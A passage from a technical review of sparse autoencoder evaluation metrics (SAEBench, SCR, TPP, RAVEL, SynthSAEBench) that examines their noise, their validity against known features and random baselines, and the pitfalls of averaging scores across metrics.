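| BatchTopK, 50 active | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| BatchTopK, 100 active | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.062 |
| Matryoshka, 50 active | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |
| Matryoshka, 100 active | +0.039 | +0.007 | −0.021 | −0.046 |

SCR did worse, falling during training for both BatchTopK SAEs at every ablation size, including 10 latents, and for both Matryoshka SAEs at 50 latents or more. Sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's Disentangle score all rose.

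Chanin argues that a score that falls during training must be responding to something other than quality, and that it implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He did not test the second claim, because he dropped the snapshots from before training. The first claim is also open to question, because feature splitting might increase during training and lower both scores, as it may do in wider SAEs. The BatchTopK SAEs declined more on SCR than the Matryoshka SAEs did, which fits this explanation. Measuring absorption during training might have helped settle the question, but the audit left that metric out because it diagnoses one specific failure.

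### The conflict with the 2024 result

The 2024 paper that introduced TPP found that scores rose during training and presented this as evidence for the metric. The two studies used different settings.

| | 2024 paper | Chanin's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | 19 | 12 |
| SAE designs | TopK and standard ReLU | BatchTopK and Matryoshka |
| Part of training compared | 0 to 200 million tokens | 100 million to 1.5 billion tokens |
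| Latents zeroed | Up to 50 | 2 to 500 |
| Language model judge filters the latents | Yes | No |

The results probably differ mainly because they cover different parts of training. In the 2024 experiment, most of the rise came in the first 65 million tokens, while Chanin's fitted lines begin at 100 million. When Karvonen and colleagues evaluated SAEBench's SAEs at six points in training, they found that the SAEs had reached most of their final performance on many metrics by 50 million tokens. So TPP could rise quickly at first, then drift upwards at small ablation sizes and downwards at large ones.

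The studies also agree better when the ablation sizes are similar. With 10 latents, TPP rose for all four of Chanin's SAEs, and with 20 it rose for three. The studies conflict only at about 50 latents, where the 2024 paper used a judge to discard latents unrelated to the class. Without a judge, latents later in the ranking are more likely to be included by chance, and zeroing them damages other probes. Nobody has run TPP with and without the judge on the same SAEs, so the judge's effect remains a guess.

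### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers who propose a new training method usually compare SAEs that differ in only one respect. To imitate this, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the activation from nested subsets of its latents as well as from all of them. The variants differed only in how many subsets each training step used, and Chanin trained each one with three random seeds.

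He then split the variance of every metric into three parts: differences between variants, differences between training seeds, and changes between snapshots of one training run. The relevant quantity is

share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_snapshot)

In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. On the real SAEs, only seven of the 34 metrics exceeded 0.20. Four of them are basic statistics, such as reconstruction error and the fraction of latents that are ever active. The other three are sae-probes at k = 1 (0.27) and k = 5 (0.25) and RAVEL's Disentangle score (0.25). SCR and TPP with 10 latents had shares of 0.09 and 0.10.

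RAVEL only just belongs on the list. The training seed accounted for as much of the variance in its scores as the variant did, and its rankings of the four variants had an average correlation of only 0.20 between seeds, compared with 0.67 for sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5. Nine metrics, including SCR and TPP with 10 latents, ranked a different variant best with each of the three seeds. Chanin points out that random rankings would do this 38 per cent of the time.

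A metric that fails to separate the variants isn't necessarily bad. The variants differ in reconstruction error but could match concepts equally well, in which case a perfect test of concept matching would give them the same score. The earlier set of four very different SAEs is a fairer test of what the metrics can detect. For that set, Chanin divided the spread between SAEs by the fluctuation between snapshots. The ratio was 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 3.5 to 3.9 for SCR with up to 20 latents, 2.6 for RAVEL's Disentangle score and only 1.1 to 1.6 for TPP with 5 or 10 latents. SCR can therefore distinguish between SAEs that differ enough, and does so better than RAVEL. The ratio doesn't show whether SCR ranks the better SAE first, which can only be checked when we already know which SAE is better.

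### A model with 16,384 known features

For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) created artificial activations from features they chose themselves, without using a language model. Each activation is a sum of the kind the superposition hypothesis describes, built from 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions plus a constant, with an average of 34 features active at once. They call the benchmark a lower-bound test, since an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to succeed on a real language model.

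Korznikov and colleagues had also used artificial activations, but their features were independent of one another. SynthSAEBench adds hierarchy and correlation. Its 16,384 features include 128 trees, each with a root and three generations below it. Every feature above the last generation has four children, so each tree contains 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. The trees hold 10,880 features in total, and the remaining 5,504 are not in any tree.

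To produce an activation, the program draws a random number for each feature and turns the feature on if the number is above a threshold, which is higher for rarer features. The random numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to occur together. The program then turns off every child feature whose parent is off, just as nothing can be a golden retriever without being a dog. It also keeps at most one child of each parent, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Finally, it gives each active feature a random strength.

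Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, so that the features outnumber the latents, as they do in SAEs for real language models. The audit assumes that these SAEs learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. The remaining features serve as a control, since an SAE should get no credit for features it had no room to learn.

When the true features are known, two scores compare an SAE with them directly. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, so that their directions match as closely as possible overall, and averages the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. The F1 score pairs each latent with its best-matching feature and measures how well the latent's firing predicts that the feature is present.

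F1 comes closer than MCC to measuring whether a latent matches a concept, because MCC ignores when the latent is active. Suppose a latent has exactly the right direction and is active every time its feature is present, but is active twice as often as the feature overall. Its cosine similarity with the feature is 1, but half of its activations are false positives, so its F1 score is 0.67.

Some findings from SAEs trained on language models also appear on the artificial data. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their latents one at a time, improved reconstruction without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take such similarities as evidence that results on the artificial data carry over to language models. This is slightly circular, because some of the results they match come from SAEBench, and the audit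 then uses the artificial data to judge SAEBench's metrics.

### Correlations with the truth

The audit compares 35 SAEs of five designs, with each design trained at seven L0 levels from 15 to 45. Chanin built artificial versions of three evaluations: probing, TPP and SCR. For probing, the task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether feature 12 or feature 123 is active, just as "the letter L" covers both capital and small letters. For TPP, the classes are four children of the same parent. For SCR, the two labels are features, or pairs of features, from different trees.

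The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the true score across the 35 SAEs, where 1 means identical rankings. The three values in each cell are for k = 1, 4 and 16 in probing, and for 10, 100 and 500 zeroed latents in TPP and SCR.

| Evaluation | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, single learnable features | +0.70, +0.76, +0.49 | +0.31, +0.46, −0.22 |
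| Probing, combinations of learnable features | +0.48, +0.68, +0.87 | +0.47, +0.37, +0.51 |
| Probing, single features outside the SAE | +0.01, +0.23, +0.19 | −0.35, −0.58, −0.37 |
| TPP, learnable features | −0.03, +0.46, +0.60 | −0.69, −0.57, −0.49 |
| TPP, features outside the SAE | +0.42, +0.75, +0.71 | −0.03, +0.36, +0.25 |
| SCR, learnable features | +0.65, −0.15, −0.64 | +0.41, −0.34, −0.42 |

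Sparse probing correlates best with MCC, at about +0.5 to +0.9 on features the SAE could learn, but it distinguishes poorly between good SAEs. On single features with k = 16, nearly every SAE's accuracy was above 99 per cent, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The weaker correlations with F1 are surprising, because probing uses only the latents' activations and F1 is the score that depends on them. Chanin explains that the probe learns its own cut-off, so a latent that is often weakly active when its feature is absent loses little in probing but a lot in F1. A good probing score is therefore better evidence that the activations contain a usable signal than that the latent is active only when the concept is present.

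Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either true score, MCC or F1. TPP fails this test at 10 latents, where its correlation is about zero with MCC and −0.69 with F1. At every ablation size in the table, TPP also tracks MCC more closely on features outside the SAE than on learnable ones.

Some of these correlations may reflect L0 more than feature quality. F1 falls as L0 rises in most of the designs, while MCC rises gently or levels off. If denser SAEs score higher on TPP here, as they do on Gemma, TPP would correlate negatively with F1 for that reason alone. Comparing SAEs at the same L0 would remove the problem but leave only five SAEs at each level.

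### Why a perfect SAE can lose

The audit also includes an SAE that Chanin constructed from the true features. Its 4,096 directions are the first 4,096 of those features and its activations are exactly right, so its MCC and F1 are both 1. On SCR with 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than this constructed SAE.

Chanin doesn't trace the cause, but the design of SCR suggests two possible causes. Zeroing a latent doesn't adjust the biased probe's cut-off, and SCR zeroes a fixed number of latents. If an SAE represents the spurious feature with one latent, SCR still zeroes nine others at an ablation size of 10, and 499 others at 500. Some of these are likely to carry the label that the probe should keep. SCR would waste fewer ablations on a worse SAE that spreads the spurious feature over many latents. This could explain why the correlation with MCC falls from +0.65 at 10 latents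 to −0.64 at 500.

Large ablations gave misleading SCR results both on artificial data and in the training runs on Gemma. For TPP, the two checks conflict. On artificial data, TPP tracked MCC best with 500 latents and not at all with 10, but on Gemma it rose with training at 10 latents and fell at 500. Each ablation size passes one check and fails the other, so a researcher could not adopt any setting with confidence. This supports Chanin's advice against using TPP, although it is evidence that TPP is inconsistent, not that it is always wrong.

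Chanin also tried three other versions of the artificial data, in which features were active half as often, were active 1.5 times as often, or varied more in strength. SCR's correlation with MCC at 10 latents ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 among the trained SAEs. He thinks this range is too wide to be sampling noise, but each version had only five trained SAEs, and a random ordering of five SAEs has a correlation of 0.3 or more about a third of the time. TPP did better on the new versions than on the original, with correlations of +0.65 to +0.77 on learnable features, though those figures include the perfect SAE and three deliberately damaged ones, which make the ranking easier. The new data weakened the control for sparse probing. In two of the versions, probing scores for features outside the SAE had correlations of about +0.7 with MCC, probably because other latents gave the probe indirect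 evidence of those features.

### What artificial activations cannot test

The activations in SynthSAEBench don't feed into later layers or affect any answer, so the audit's ground truth consists only of which features are present and which directions represent them. The audit can therefore validate a metric only as a measure of concept matching. SCR and TPP can run on artificial data because they measure effects on probes, which are also available there.

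RAVEL needs a language model that can recall facts such as where Paris is, so Chanin could not test it against known features. He still recommends reporting its Disentangle score by default, because the score has little noise and rises during training. Those properties make it a reliable measurement, but no comparison with known features shows that it ranks SAEs correctly. RAVEL is also the only one of the six that uses the language model's answers after an intervention, so the ground-truth part of the audit did not test any measure of changes in model behaviour.

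Even for concept matching, the artificial test is easier than the real one. Its labels come directly from the features, so each labelled concept is a feature by definition. A language model may have no single feature for "nurse", so a metric that works perfectly on SynthSAEBench could still be misleading on a real model.

### Damaged SAEs on Gemma

Another way to check a metric, which works on real language models, is to test it on SAEs that should score badly. Chanin made two such controls from the Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents. In one, he shuffled the decoder, so that each latent was active on the same tokens as before but added another latent's direction. In the other, he made all the weights random and adjusted the threshold to keep L0 the same. The scores below come from a reduced set of tasks, so they are not comparable with the earlier ones.

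| SAE | sae-probes, k = 5 | SCR, 10 latents | TPP, 10 latents | RAVEL, Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.881 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.881 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
| Random | 0.745 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

Probing measures little of what a latent does to the model, as the shuffled SAE shows. Its latents detect concepts exactly as well as before, so its probing score is identical, even though altering one would push the model in an unrelated direction. SCR falls to zero because it depends on the decoder directions.

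TPP also falls to almost zero. Chanin says this drop is well outside the noise, but that seems overstated. The drop is 0.042, only about one and a half times the standard deviation of the intact SAE's score over three runs (0.029).

The RAVEL scores of 0.29 are far below the 0.5 that an intervention would get by doing nothing. Poor reconstruction probably causes most of the drop by losing facts, since two quite different kinds of damage led to almost the same score. A low RAVEL score for a broken SAE is therefore reassuring, but it isn't strong evidence that the metric detects badly separated attributes.

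### SAEs trained on untrained language models

An experimenter can train a normal SAE on an untrained language model instead of damaging the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues did this with Pythia-1B, training one set of TopK SAEs on the model with its random starting weights and another on the model with its final weights. They gave each SAE 16,000 latents and 100 million training tokens.

On sparse probing and SCR, the SAEs for the trained model scored much higher than those for the untrained model, which did about as well as single entries of the residual stream, or worse. On TPP, however, the SAEs for the untrained model scored higher.

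Karvonen and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of a poor metric. TPP measures changes in probe accuracy within one model, and probes on an untrained model start from a lower accuracy.

The difference in baselines makes the comparison awkward but doesn't obviously explain the direction of the result. At the sparse probing accuracies of 84 per cent for the untrained model and 94 per cent for the trained one, the untrained model's probe can lose only 34 points before it falls to chance, while the trained model's can lose 44. This should make a high TPP score harder to get for the untrained model. However, a less accurate probe may have more texts close to its cut-off, so a small change could flip more of its classifications. Reporting the damage to the targeted probe and to the others separately, as a fraction of what each could lose, would have made the reply easier to assess.

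Another explanation is that latents in an untrained model respond to individual words. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on versions of those models with randomised weights, and on a control in which every token got a new random embedding each time it appeared. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated that latent.

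In the larger models, these interpretability scores were similar for trained and randomised versions, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. In smaller models, the randomised versions did worse, which agrees with an earlier result on one-layer models.

Heap and colleagues found the difference when they looked at how many distinct tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if they represent more abstract concepts. In randomised models, each latent responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. One suggested explanation is that text is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and a random network largely preserves this structure.

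If one of these latents is active only on the word "dentist", it matches a real concept, and a correct description of it deserves a high score. But it reveals nothing that the language model learned, and altering it cannot change useful behaviour because the model has none. Such latents could also do well on TPP, because zeroing the ones for "dentist" and "teeth" would damage the dentist probe without affecting the filmmaker probe. This is a conjecture, since Heap and colleagues did not test TPP.

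### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model but randomized part of the SAE. In the frozen-decoder version, the latents' decoder directions stay at random values, and the encoder learns when to activate each latent. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder weights stay random, and training changes only the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction starts at random and can move during training, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

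They conclude that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. The RAVEL figure comes from the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. The SAE has 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, so if the starting directions are evenly spread, the one nearest to any given feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it, or an angle of 84 degrees. Turning it by 37 degrees leaves 47 degrees, a similarity of 0.68. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a rough version of any feature, as long as it doesn't need the same latent for two of them.

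With a fully frozen decoder, the SAE scored 0.57 to 0.62 on RAVEL, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE at the same sparsity levels. The frozen-encoder version scored 0.63. If doing nothing scores 0.5, an SAE with random decoder directions gets roughly a third to a half of the benefit of full training. That is far less than the full benefit, but it is still a worrying amount for random directions, and it supports the suspicion that a trained mask can produce a working swap from poor features.

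The frozen decoder is the wrong control for sparse probing, because probing ignores the decoder, as Chanin's shuffled SAE showed, and the encoder in this version is fully trained. At an L0 of 225, the frozen-decoder SAE and the normal one both scored 0.70, which is evidence that an encoder can learn useful latents without good decoder directions. The frozen-encoder SAE is a better control. It scored 0.65, the same as the baseline that Karvonen and colleagues report for single entries of the residual stream in this layer. The 0.05 gap between it and the normal SAE is larger than the 0.035 that Chanin considers reliable for this test, so training the encoder improves the score, but not by much.

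Korznikov and colleagues attribute the high baselines to the number of latents. Among tens of thousands of random latents, some will correlate with any label by chance, and the probing procedure selects those. They did not run SCR or TPP in their main experiments. Chanin's random SAE, which had no trained weights, scored below the intact SAE on all six evaluations, so the metrics can at least detect a complete absence of learning. It still reached 0.745 on sae-probes, and Chanin warns that someone who saw only that score might think the SAE was weak but meaningful.

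Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They suggest that anyone proposing a new design also train frozen versions of it, and claim an improvement only if the full version clearly beats the frozen ones.

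## What averages and win counts across metrics hide

Averaging SAEBench's eight metrics, or counting wins across them, gives a single verdict on which SAE is best, but it combines measurements of different things. The table sorts the metrics by what the experimenter alters, what is measured afterwards and where the labels come from.

| Metric | SAEBench's heading | Intervenes on | Reads out | Source of labels | Bears on |
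|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Concept detection | Nothing | A probe on one to five latents | Annotated texts | Concept matching |
| Feature absorption | Concept detection | Nothing | Latents' projections onto a probe direction | The token's spelling | Concept matching |
| Automated interpretability | Interpretability | Nothing | The latent's activation | A language model's description of the latent | Concept matching |
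| SCR | Feature disentanglement | Latents, set to zero | A biased probe | Texts with two labels each | Neither sense directly |
| TPP | Feature disentanglement | Latents, set to zero | One probe per class | Texts with one class each | Neither sense directly |
| Unlearning | Feature disentanglement | Latents, set to negative values | The model's answers | Exam questions | Behaviour change |
| RAVEL | None | Latents, swapped between prompts | The model's answers | Facts the model already knows | Behaviour change |
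| Loss recovered | Reconstruction | The whole activation | The model's next-token predictions | The text itself | Neither sense, for single latents |

Only the last three metrics depend on what the language model outputs, and loss recovered does not test individual latents.

### Loss recovered and unlearning

Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation:

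loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Each H is a cross-entropy loss, the average negative log of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. H_orig is the loss of the unaltered model, H* is the loss with the reconstruction in place of the original activation, and H₀ is the loss with the whole activation set to zero.

Setting a whole activation to zero does so much damage that most SAEs look good by comparison. Suppose the model's cross-entropy loss is 2.5 normally (H_orig), 12.5 with the activation set to zero (H₀) and 3.0 with the activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction (H*). The score is 9.5/10, or 0.95, although the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token has fallen by 39 per cent.

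A high score also doesn't require meaningful latents. Karvonen and colleagues treat the principal components of the activation as latents to provide a baseline for all their charts. This baseline reconstructs the activation perfectly, but nearly all its components are active at once.

In the unlearning test, an experimenter tries to make the model forget dangerous biology and nothing else. They discard latents that are active too often on Wikipedia text and, of the rest, keep the 10 or 20 that are active most often on a biology corpus. Whenever one of these latents is active, they set it to a negative value. The model then answers multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology and on unrelated subjects such as US history and geography. Both sets include only questions that the unaltered model gets right in every ordering of the options.

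Karvonen and colleagues try 16 combinations of settings for each SAE. They keep those that leave accuracy on the unrelated questions above 99 per cent, and use the lowest biology accuracy among them as the result.

This result comes from the model's own answers, but it doesn't show that the latents carry biological knowledge. The intervention applies only where the latents are active, mostly in biology text, so latents that disrupt the model there could do as well as latents that remove specific facts.

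### One heading for two kinds of effect

Karvonen and colleagues group unlearning, SCR and TPP under "feature disentanglement", although SCR and TPP measure effects on probes and unlearning measures an effect on the model's answers.

SAEBench doesn't include RAVEL under any heading in its list of metrics, but calls it a disentanglement metric when discussing the results. "Good at disentanglement" can therefore mean that ablation changes the predictions of a classifier the experimenters trained, that it changes the model's exam answers, or that a swap changes one fact the model states about a city.

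### Five wins out of eight

In SAEBench's best-known result, Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight metrics, mainly at an L0 between 40 and 200, but the wins were unevenly distributed.

| What the metric bears on | Matryoshka leads | Matryoshka does not lead |
|---|---|---|
| Concept matching | Sparse probing, absorption | Automated interpretability |
| Probe effect | SCR, TPP | |
| Behaviour change | RAVEL | Unlearning |
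| Whole reconstruction | | Loss recovered |

Matryoshka SAEs lead on four of the five metrics that don't use the language model's output and on one of the three that do. The abstract of *SAEBench* describes them as substantially better on feature disentanglement metrics, but they don't lead on unlearning, the only one of those metrics that tests behaviour.

The design's failure to win on unlearning is weak evidence against it. Karvonen and colleagues could use only one unlearning test set, because Gemma-2-2B scored too low on the others for them to measure unlearning. On the set they used, even the ReLU SAEs did about as well as the other SAEs.

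Four of the five wins also overlap as evidence. SCR and TPP use the same two datasets and rank latents in nearly the same way. Sparse probing also draws on those datasets, and the absorption metric uses sparse probing to find a letter's main latents. All four metrics give higher scores to an SAE that has a few general latents for labels like "nurse", "female" or "starts with S", and Matryoshka training is designed to preserve general latents. The four wins could therefore largely reflect a single advantage. If we drop SCR and TPP, as Chanin recommends, the count becomes three out of six.

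Karvonen and colleagues warn that the metrics "cannot be meaningfully combined into a single score". People want SAEs for different purposes, the metrics differ in scale and noise, and any choice of weights would be arbitrary. They name the five metrics in their win count, but the count is still a combined score that gives every metric the same weight and treats a narrow lead like a wide one.

### Two SAEs with the same average

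Consider two invented SAEs, P and Q, and four metrics scaled so that 0 matches a trivial baseline and 1 matches a supervised skyline.

| Metric | SAE P | SAE Q |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Absorption (higher means less of it) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| RAVEL | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Unlearning | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 |

P is the better choice for searching conversations for mentions of pathogens, because its latents follow labelled concepts well, but Q is better for stopping the model from answering questions about pathogens. The two SAEs have the same average score and win two metrics each, so neither summary helps someone choose between them.

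Let w be the total weight on the two concept-matching metrics, with the rest on the two behavioural ones. P averages 0.80 on concept matching and 0.30 on behaviour, and Q has these the other way round, so

score of P = 0.80w + 0.30(1 − w) = 0.30 + 0.50w

score of Q = 0.30w + 0.80(1 − w) = 0.80 − 0.50w

P wins whenever w is above 0.5. At w = 0.6 it leads 0.60 to 0.50, and at w = 0.4 it trails by the same margin.

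Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because w then depends on which metrics are included. Suppose we add SCR and TPP, and P scores 0.60 on both while Q scores 0.40. P now has the higher average, 0.57 to 0.50, and wins on four metrics to Q's two, although neither SAE's effect on the language model has changed. In SAEBench, metrics that don't use the model's output would receive five eighths of the weight in a simple average.

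The scale of each metric also matters, because doing nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL but 0 on SCR. For automated interpretability, the language model that judges a latent sees 14 texts, 10 of them random and 4 chosen because they activate the latent. If none of the random texts activates it, a judge that always answers "not active" is right on 71 per cent of the texts. This may be why Chanin's fully random SAE still scored 0.69 on this metric, compared with 0.79 for the intact SAE.

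For example, suppose one SAE scores 0.80 on sparse probing and 0.60 on RAVEL, while another scores 0.75 and 0.65. Both average 0.70. If we rescale only RAVEL, so that doing nothing scores 0 and the skyline of 0.87 scores 1, the RAVEL scores become 0.27 and 0.41. The first SAE then averages 0.54 and the second 0.58. Both calculations are defensible, and neither involves an explicit decision about how much weight behaviour should get.

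SAEBench contains a real but milder version of the contrast between P and Q. Karvonen and colleagues tested Google's Gemma Scope SAEs at several layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Sparse probing scores rose in later layers, while unlearning worked best in earlier ones. In the last layer tested for each model, unlearning had almost no effect, however many latents the SAE had. Averaging the two metrics would make the layers look more alike than they are.

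The best layers differ even among behavioural measures. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov's output scores tended to be high in the last third of the layers, where unlearning failed. Unlearning may fail there for the same reason as the original absorption test, because the model has already moved the relevant information to the final token. If so, a single score for "behavioural effect" is too broad unless it specifies which behaviour was measured and where.

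### How far rankings agree

Combining metrics would do little harm if they usually ranked SAEs in the same order. To test whether they do, Chanin calculated the Spearman rank correlation between every pair of metrics, excluding any metric whose differences between SAEs were smaller than its fluctuations.

| SAEs compared | Metrics included | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Four very different SAEs (BatchTopK and Matryoshka, each at two sparsity levels) | 30 | +0.44 |
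| Four similar Matryoshka SAEs | 17 | +0.08 |

With four SAEs, a correlation of +0.4 is fairly loose agreement. For example, two metrics could rank the same SAE first, while the runner-up on one comes last on the other.

The average of +0.44 probably overstates how well different tests agree. The 30 metrics include the same benchmark at several settings, such as SCR with 10 and 20 latents, and several closely related measures of reconstruction. Most of these probably agree with each other. Chanin also doesn't separate pairs of metrics that measure the same thing from pairs that measure different things, so the average can't show whether SAEs that match concepts well also change behaviour well.

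The +0.08 is harder to interpret, because the four Matryoshka SAEs may be almost equally good. Some of the disagreements were between versions of the same test. For example, sparse probing with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4. Whatever the cause, someone comparing small changes to a training method can get a different winner by choosing another metric or another setting of the same metric.

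In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison across the two senses. They trained 90 SAEs across five designs, six sparsity levels and three language models, and calculated SAEBench's automated interpretability score and AxBench's steering score for each.

They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two scores rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Tau was 0.30, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Excluding ties, the two scores ranked about 65 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with the 50 per cent expected from unrelated scores.

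The agreement depended on sparsity. Tau was 0.54 among SAEs with an L0 near 50, 0.18 at 160 and −0.22 at 520. The average over the six sparsity levels was 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Each level also combines SAEs from three language models, so some of the remaining agreement may come from differences between the models rather than between the SAE designs.

The two scores also depend partly on the same descriptions. Wang and colleagues took the steering concepts from latents they had already described for the interpretability test. A bad description would lower both scores, because the judge would predict activation on the wrong texts and check the steered answers for the wrong concept. This could have increased the correlation.

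Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the relationship between interpretability and steering disappears among the latents that steer best. They selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and found a tau of −0.07. But this tau relates interpretability to the percentage improvement in steering after selection, not to the steering score itself. An SAE whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.20 improves by 100 per cent, while one whose score rises from 0.20 to 0.35 improves by 75 per cent but still steers better. The result therefore shows that interpretability doesn't predict which SAEs benefit most from selection, but not that interpretability and steering are unrelated once good latents have been chosen.

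### When agreement is evidence of quality

A defender of win counts could reply that each metric has its own flaws, so an SAE that does well on many different metrics is probably good in general rather than lucky on one test.

This is a sound argument when the flaws are independent. Suppose each of five metrics has a 70 per cent chance of preferring the better of two SAEs, and we start with no idea which is better. If the metrics make independent mistakes and all five prefer the same SAE, the odds that it is better are

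(0.7/0.3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1

If the metrics are always wrong in the same cases, five that agree provide no more evidence than one, and the odds are only 7 to 3. The metrics in SAEBench are somewhere between this extreme and fully independent errors. Adding RAVEL's result to SCR's provides more evidence than adding TPP's, because RAVEL uses different data, a different way of choosing latents and a different readout.

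The SAEs being compared also need similar L0 values, because sparsity alone can raise several scores together. For this reason, Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing each design across a range of sparsity levels.

Even when the metrics' errors are independent, agreement among them supports a claim about general quality only if they include good tests of both concept matching and steering, and the SAE does well on both. Ten excellent tests of concept matching are no better evidence about steering than one.

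By this standard, the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs match concepts better is reasonably good. They led on sparse probing and absorption, and matched the known features best on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data. The evidence that they are better for changing model behaviour is much weaker and comes mainly from RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues say that Matryoshka SAEs are often not superior above an L0 of 200, and RAVEL scores were highest in that range.

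### How later papers report the scores

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the design in its current form, lists four advantages in its abstract: better sparse probing, better "targeted concept erasure" (the name under which the SHIFT-based test and TPP first appeared), more disentangled representations and less absorption. None of these is a change in what a language model outputs. The paper also reports slightly worse reconstruction.

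Bussmann and colleagues use "disentangled" in yet another sense, measuring it by how similar the latents' decoder directions are to one another. This requires neither an intervention nor labels. The angles between directions don't show what activates a latent or what the language model does with it, though directions at wide angles may be easier to tell apart.

Part of their argument for the design concerns the language model. They point out that an SAE that splits "punctuation mark" into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks may have lost the general concept that the model uses. That would be a good reason to prefer an SAE with a general latent. But testing it would require altering that latent and checking whether the model's treatment of punctuation changes, and the scores in the abstract do not include such a test.

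*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which builds on the design, summarises the earlier results as showing that Matryoshka SAEs tend to be best or nearly best on sparse probing, targeted concept removal and SCR. The summary omits RAVEL, the only behavioural test among the five wins.

*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) simplifies the result further, into a general ranking. It says that SAEBench identifies Matryoshka as the strongest-performing SAE, without mentioning that the lead was on five metrics within one range of L0.

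Their own benchmark is a clear case of choosing weights to produce agreement. It contains 5,000 pairs of stories, each pair giving two contrasting accounts of the same subject. For each pair, the experimenter averages every latent's activation over each story and calculates two quantities. The contrastive score C is the largest difference between the two stories on any latent. The independence score I is the largest difference, again on any latent, between the pair and the average over the whole dataset. With S for the SAE's sparsity term, the final score is

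C + I − 0.25S

Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement with SAEBench's automated interpretability scores. Adding the sparsity term raised the rank correlation from 0.55 to 0.71. They report this agreement on the same SAEs they used to choose the weight, so it may be lower on others. Both scores depend only on what activates the latents, so their agreement adds no evidence about model behaviour, although the benchmark's subtitle describes it as an evaluation of "general interpretability".

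None of these three papers summarises SAE quality with one result for concept matching and another for behaviour. Wang and colleagues do report the two separately for all 90 of their SAEs, which let them find that the scores agree only weakly. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had also separated interpretability from control in their 2024 tests on GPT-2 small.

Reporting the metrics separately would take little extra work for SAEs already run through SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues provide a website that can plot the metrics against one another for hundreds of SAEs. Plotting sparse probing against RAVEL at similar L0 values would show which designs do well on both, without requiring anyone to decide how to weight the two scores.
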